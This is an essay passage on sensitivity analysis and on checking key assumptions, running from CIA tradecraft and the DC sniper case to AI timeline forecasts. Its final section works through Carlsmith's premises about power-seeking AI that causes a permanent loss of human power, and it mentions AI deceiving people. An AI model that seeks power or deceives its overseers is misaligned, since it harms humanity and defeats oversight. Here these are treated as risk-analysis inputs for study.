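Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1996, read papers it had already published. According to Jack Davis's introduction to Heuer's book, MacEachin found that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument and another third had a flawed one. He responded with "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to state their assumptions about the key variables openly. He called the variables "drivers" and the assumptions "linchpins" because many CIA staff disliked academic vocabulary. He also urged analysts to tell readers which changes in circumstances would make a different outcome more likely.

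Suppose an analyst predicts that a government will survive the year. The army's loyalty is a driver, and the assumption that officers will stay loyal as long as they are paid is a linchpin. A missed payday is one of the changes the analyst would warn readers about.

A related procedure is the Key Assumptions Check, which *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual the US government issued in 2009, recommends using at the start of a project. It has four steps:

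1. Review the current analytic line, meaning what the analysts now believe and why.
2. Write down all the premises behind it, including unstated ones.
3. Challenge each premise.
4. Keep only those that must be true for the conclusion to hold.

The manual's example is the sniper who terrorised the Washington area in October 2002. Pherson Associates' *The D.C. Sniper Case* (2009) covers the first few days, which began with five murders in 16 hours in the Maryland suburbs. By 4 October, television profilers agreed that the killer was a white man with a military background and a grievance. The police were looking for a white truck. Together, these beliefs contain at least four assumptions.

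| Assumption | Reason to believe it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The killer is white | Official profilers said about 80% of such killers had been | The same figure leaves one chance in five, and the profilers were unsure |
| He acts alone | Television profilers described one man | The witness who reported the white truck saw two men in it |
| He has a military background | He killed at long range with single shots | Civilians can learn to shoot too |
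| He drives a white truck | A landscaper saw one speed away from the fourth murder | Maryland had over 70,000 white trucks, and other witnesses described dark or blue cars |

None of the four assumptions passes the last step, because the murders could have happened as they did even if any of them were false. They were reasonable leads but poor grounds for ruling people out. The search depended most on the assumption about the truck, because it determined which vehicles officers stopped at gunpoint.

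Heuer's questions apply well here. The killer could have changed vehicles, or the truck's driver could have been fleeing the gunfire. To find out, the police could have logged every other vehicle witnesses mentioned. The log would have included a blue car carrying two black men near the first shot, an older dark Caprice at the murder on Thursday evening, and a dark car with New Jersey plates at Friday's shooting in Virginia.

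The police eventually arrested a black man, who was an army veteran, and a black teenager in a blue Caprice. In the preceding weeks, officers had looked the car up in their databases many times and let it go. A Washington detective had sent out an alert for a Caprice on 7 October. The street was badly lit, so the witnesses had said the car was "possibly" burgundy, but the alert described it as burgundy.

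According to the manual, an explicit check could have stopped the police from narrowing the search too early. That is easier to believe in hindsight, because each report of another car was weak by itself. The shot didn't seem to have come from where the first witness saw the blue car, the Virginia description may have reached the police much later, and a red Toyota seen leaving the scene of one murder belonged to an innocent man. Knowing about the danger also wasn't enough to prevent it. The police chief, Charles Moose, publicly warned against focusing too narrowly while his officers were stopping white trucks.

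### Do the techniques work?

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed a law requiring American intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. The agencies had done little to find out whether these techniques worked.

In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) reviewed 63 intelligence products. They found structured techniques in 6 of 29 CIA assessments, 4 of 14 products from the National Intelligence Council and 8 of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers. The 18 products that used them generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that present trends would continue.

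This evidence is weaker than it sounds. More than half of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and such a paper will naturally cover more outcomes. Analysts also chose when to use a technique, so the two groups of papers may have differed anyway. And the reviewers judged the quality of the arguments, not whether the conclusions turned out to be right.

Only one of the 63 was built around an assumptions check. It examined four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, setting out the evidence for and against each and what would follow if it were wrong. It also looked for signs that an assumption had once been correct but no longer was, which is close to Heuer's second question. Artner and colleagues thought the paper was effective. They also found a National Intelligence Council memo that depended on a doubtful assumption and would have benefited from the same check.

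Most of the controlled experiments concern ACH or something close to it. Artner and colleagues describe two early projects, from 2000 and 2004. The 2000 project ran two experiments on structured hypothesis testing, which markedly improved accuracy in one but had little effect in the other. In the 2004 project, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what you already believe), but only among people with no intelligence background.

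A later experiment measured accuracy more directly. Fifty British analysts judged which of four tribes a detainee belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH and then use it. All the analysts knew each tribe's size and how common 12 traits were in it. From these figures, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, treating the traits as independent.

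The analysts using ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, while random answers would have been off by 33. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that ACH helped. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they came to 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

ACH did help the analysts see which evidence mattered, which is the purpose of a sensitivity analysis, but it didn't improve their probabilities. When the analysts rated how useful each trait was for identifying the tribe, the ratings of those using ACH had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others.

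The scoring may be partly to blame, because the version of ACH that agencies teach adds up only the evidence against each hypothesis and ignores even strong evidence in favour. Heuer called counting the minuses a rough ranking and told analysts not to treat the table's result as their conclusion. Adjusting each analyst's four answers so that they added up to 100% helped more than ACH did, cutting the average error by 35%.

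The experiment didn't test whether the analysts could find linchpins, though, because the researchers supplied every figure and told them to assume that the detainee was truthful.

By 2023, published research gave some support to brainstorming and to devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the favoured view, but not to ACH. Of the two supported techniques, devil's advocacy is more like the assumptions check, but Artner and colleagues mention studies in which it didn't lead to real rethinking and sometimes made people more confident in the view being challenged.

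None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check itself. Its advocates support it with reasoning and with examples, such as the sniper case, that they chose knowing the outcome. A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give analysts case files that each contain one false premise, have half of the analysts use the check, and count how often each group finds the false premise.

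### When there is a model but no agreed probabilities

Policy models often have plenty of numbers, but the people who must act on them disagree about how likely each value is. A Monte Carlo simulation would then reflect only the judgments of whoever chose the distributions.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for this situation. Analysts start with a plan and run it through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. They mark the runs in which the plan fails, for example by costing too much, and use a search algorithm to find a short description of what those runs have in common. Decision makers then judge whether these conditions are plausible enough to justify changing the plan. If they change it, the analysts test the new version in the same way.

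One example is the long-term water plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which serves a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. In model runs, the plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped, climate change hit imported water harder than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. One-way analysis could have missed this combination. The agency could then compare additions to its plan, such as more recycling and more efficient water use, without first settling how much the climate would change. But the share of runs that fail isn't a probability, and the search covers only the inputs and ranges that someone thought to include.

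Andrea Saltelli, who made the geometric argument against one-way analysis, wants reviewers to examine more than a model's inputs. His method, which he calls sensitivity auditing, also covers who commissioned the model, who benefits from its answer, whether it addresses the right question, and whether the modellers understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to suit their case. A sponsor's interest is a reason to look harder at how the modellers framed the problem, though it doesn't make their numbers wrong.

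His main example is the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. It estimated that unchecked climate change would do as much damage as losing at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of global output every year, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. William Nordhaus and other economists objected that the result depended on a very low discount rate. Stern's team answered with another sensitivity analysis, which they took as support for their conclusion.

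Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres replied in 2010 that this analysis had explored too little of the uncertainty. If all the doubtful inputs varied together, they argued, the damage estimates would range so widely that the model could not settle the dispute in favor of either Stern or Nordhaus. They objected to resting the case for climate policy on this kind of cost-benefit calculation, and more runs of the same model would not have answered that objection.

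## Which assumptions drove forecasts of AI

Nobody can yet check the Stern Review's damage estimates, but we can now compare a prominent AI forecast from 2020 with six years of data. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that matches people at enough important tasks to change the economy and society. Ajeya Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable foundation. Her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors* (2022).

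The model has four main inputs:

1. The compute requirement, or how many calculations it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Algorithmic progress, or how quickly better methods reduce that requirement.
3. The price of computing power.
4. How much developers will spend on it.

Price and spending determine how much computing power a developer can use. Effective compute is that amount multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and the forecast date is when it reaches the requirement.

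Cotra put most of her ingenuity into the first input, the computing requirement. Nobody knew what it was, so she averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan (seconds, weeks or years). Another was based on the number of calculations done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Cotra said which inputs she thought mattered most and provided an interactive version in which readers could change them. She also wrote that, of the four inputs, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

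### An error in a growth rate

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that this neglected input, algorithmic progress, caused most of the forecast's error. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared a successor to Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. By Alexander's account, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, though they ignored the trend towards longer training runs. But they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%.

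A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. In 2020 the largest training run had used about 10²³ calculations, and the requirement was roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. If growth is constant,

years needed = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

The table shows the effect of correcting the inputs one at a time and then together. This assumes that the forecasters' 3.6x was the product of 1.3x from algorithms and 2.8x from physical computing power.

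| | Yearly growth | Years to cross 12 orders | Years added by one more order |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6x | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| Physical computing power corrected | 4.7x | 17.9 | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3x | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7x | 11.7 | 1.0 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by more than eight years. Cotra would have had to lower the requirement by almost five orders of magnitude to get the same effect. A growth rate has this much influence because errors in it compound. Over 20 years, growth of 1.3x a year multiplies to about 190x, and 3x a year to about 3.5 billion x.

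The 3.6x figure is less reliable than it looks. Alexander also gives 3.6x as Epoch's figure for physical computing power alone, and the successor model originally had effective compute growing only about 2.5x a year. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, so the actual error may have been larger. The simple formula isn't meant to reproduce Cotra's 2052, since she didn't assume constant growth, partly because spending can't outgrow the economy forever.

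Cotra based the 30% mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the amount had halved about every 16 months, which is equivalent to efficiency growing 68% a year. Cotra lowered the rate to 30%, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark they can aim at directly than on a transformative AI that nobody has trained yet.

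In the simplified model, this adjustment accounts for about three and a half years of the error, and the source itself accounts for another five. The source measured progress on matching an old image classifier, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and progress has been much faster at the frontier.

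Estimates of progress based on small training runs could still be too low for the frontier. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44x over six years, or roughly 1.9x a year, well short of Epoch's 3x. One likely reason is that the models were small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

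### Would a distribution have caught it?

Cotra gave the requirement a very wide probability distribution but assumed a single path for algorithmic progress. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data. Alexander agrees that these variables needed distributions, and thinks a formal sensitivity analysis might then have identified the crucial inputs. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

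Sensitivity analysis would have helped, but probably not enough. Besides the 16-month figure, Cotra mentioned estimates for other kinds of software in which the computation needed halved every 13 to 36 months. That range corresponds to yearly efficiency growth of 1.26x to 1.9x, and varying the input across it moves the date in the simplified model by a little over five years. This would have been a good reason to study the input further. But the true rate, 3x, corresponds to halving every seven or eight months, which is far outside the range.

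A tornado diagram would probably also have put a different assumption on top, the requirement. The guesses about it covered so many orders of magnitude that its bar would have been much longer, even though each order of magnitude moved the forecast by only 1.8 years. Alexander argues that the odd guesses hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible guess, which is based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the forecast. He concedes that this may have been luck.

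At the time, the blogger Nostalgebraist came closest to finding the model's weak point. His main objection was that the model, for all its detail, rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander replies that this was one background assumption among many, and that AI seems on course to arrive before the law breaks down. Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander now thinks he was right in spirit, because the complicated model did depend on one or two rough guesses.

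Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the structure of Cotra's model. He distrusted its biological comparisons and expected researchers to find a new approach that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. He thought that either existing methods would succeed before the 2050s or someone would probably find better ones first. Alexander replies that no such break has happened and that progress has mostly been smooth and measurable. He still credits Yudkowsky's either-or argument, since existing methods succeeded early. Varying Cotra's four inputs could not have tested Yudkowsky's objection, because the model had no input for a new approach.

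### When AI speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) changed the structure of Cotra's model by adding a feedback loop. Before AI can do everything, it automates part of the economy, including research on chips and algorithms. Investors see this and spend more, so progress accelerates. A central input is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and one that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. Alexander says the changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

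Crox's review of this model is in effect a two-way sensitivity analysis. It changed the growth rates to match Epoch's data, and it lowered the requirement for full automation on the grounds that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. These are the resulting dates for automating the whole economy:

| | Original requirement (10³⁶) | Revised requirement (2 × 10³²) |
|---|---|---|
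| Original growth rates | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Revising the compute requirement moved the forecast date more than revising the growth rates did, although Alexander attributes the whole shift to around 2030 to Epoch's growth figures. The revised requirement is also less certain than the growth rates, because it depends on a judgement about what share of research tasks AI could do (Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible) and on Davidson's guess about how much more compute AI would need to do the rest.

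Newer models keep the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places itself in a line that runs from early estimates based on the brain, through Cotra and Davidson, to Epoch's own model, GATE. The line starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's processing speed to predict, wrongly, that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Building a smaller model is one way to test whether a large one needs all its inputs. Thomas Kwa did this at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, by reducing the AI Futures Model to eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, his February 2026 version predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

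If AI is already speeding up its own development, the constant growth rate in the simplified model is wrong as well. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and the text in this case was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

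That ratio depends heavily on the first line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. That would explain the pattern without AI having sped anything up. If so, the slow period understates the underlying rate of progress and the fast one overstates it. Averaging the two lines over the whole period gives a fall of roughly 0.045 a year, only about twice the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

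*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Epoch AI tested whether constant or accelerating trends better fitted four measures of capability. On three of them, it found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which make heavy use of reinforcement learning. It found none on the fourth, a set of coding problems that allows few attempts and no outside tools. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while those models were arriving. So whether the trend changed, and when, depends on what you measure.

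Evidence from another company also supports the steeper line. METR's investigators found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and they attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR but wasn't part of that investigation, estimated how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to produce this result. Better algorithms are only one part of effective compute, so they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times once she allows for uncertainty about the size and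 cause of the overall speed-up.

In the simplified model, doubling the pace squares yearly growth, from 10.7x to about 115x. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take under six years, and each additional order takes about six months. The requirement, which received most of the effort in 2020, therefore matters less as growth speeds up.

### Six premises about catastrophe

Forecasts of whether AI will cause a disaster have even less data behind them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the question into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows what the overall probability would be if that premise were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same.

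| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build highly capable AI that plans and understands how power works | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
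| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Premises 3 and 5 could raise the total most because they start lowest, at 40% each. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. To reach 10% by changing only one premise, he would have to raise either 3 or 5 to about 78%. Raising both to 56% would also be enough. Progress in AI since 2021 bears most directly on the first two premises, and someone who is now certain of both gets 9.9% without changing their views on safety.

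Carlsmith's own sensitivity tests, which used low and high values for all the premises, gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Inputs needn't be extreme to produce such a wide range, since six premises at 46% each give about 1%, and six at 86% give about 40%.

He was also concerned that the format might affect the answer. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the final probability. As a check, he condensed the six premises into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. The premises aren't quite linchpins, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if some of them were false. He would add a percentage point or two for that.

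In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow, who had tested GiveWell's models, applied the Fermi paradox paper's approach to Carlsmith's premises. He used survey answers to set distributions for the six probabilities, then simulated the result. Most draws gave a low risk, but a few gave a very high one. His headline estimate was about 1.6%.

Whether uncertainty lowers the risk depends on how you average. Suppose the right probability for premise 3 is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, and the same is true independently for premise 5, while the other four premises stay fixed. The total risk is then equally likely to be 0.3%, 2.2%, 2.2% or 15.7%. The median is 2.2%, and the geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow used for his headline, gives 2.3%. But the chance of a catastrophe is the ordinary average of the four, which is still 5.1%. As in the toy galaxy, spreading out independent inputs leaves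 the mean unchanged.

The Fermi paper asked how often the galaxy would be empty, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations. Here the quantity being averaged is the probability we want, so the average is meaningful. The low median is still useful because it means research could well show that the risk is below 5%, with a smaller chance of showing that it is much higher.

Correlation between the premises changes the average total. It rises to 8.0% if premises 3 and 5 are always both 10% or both 70%, and falls to 2.2% if one is 70% whenever the other is 10%. The estimates can be correlated even when each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, because the same mistake can affect several of them. For example, someone who underestimates how well AI can deceive people will probably put both premise 3 and premise 5 too low. Carlsmith also tried drawing the premises'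 probabilities from distributions, and noted that this narrowed his range but missed some of these correlations.
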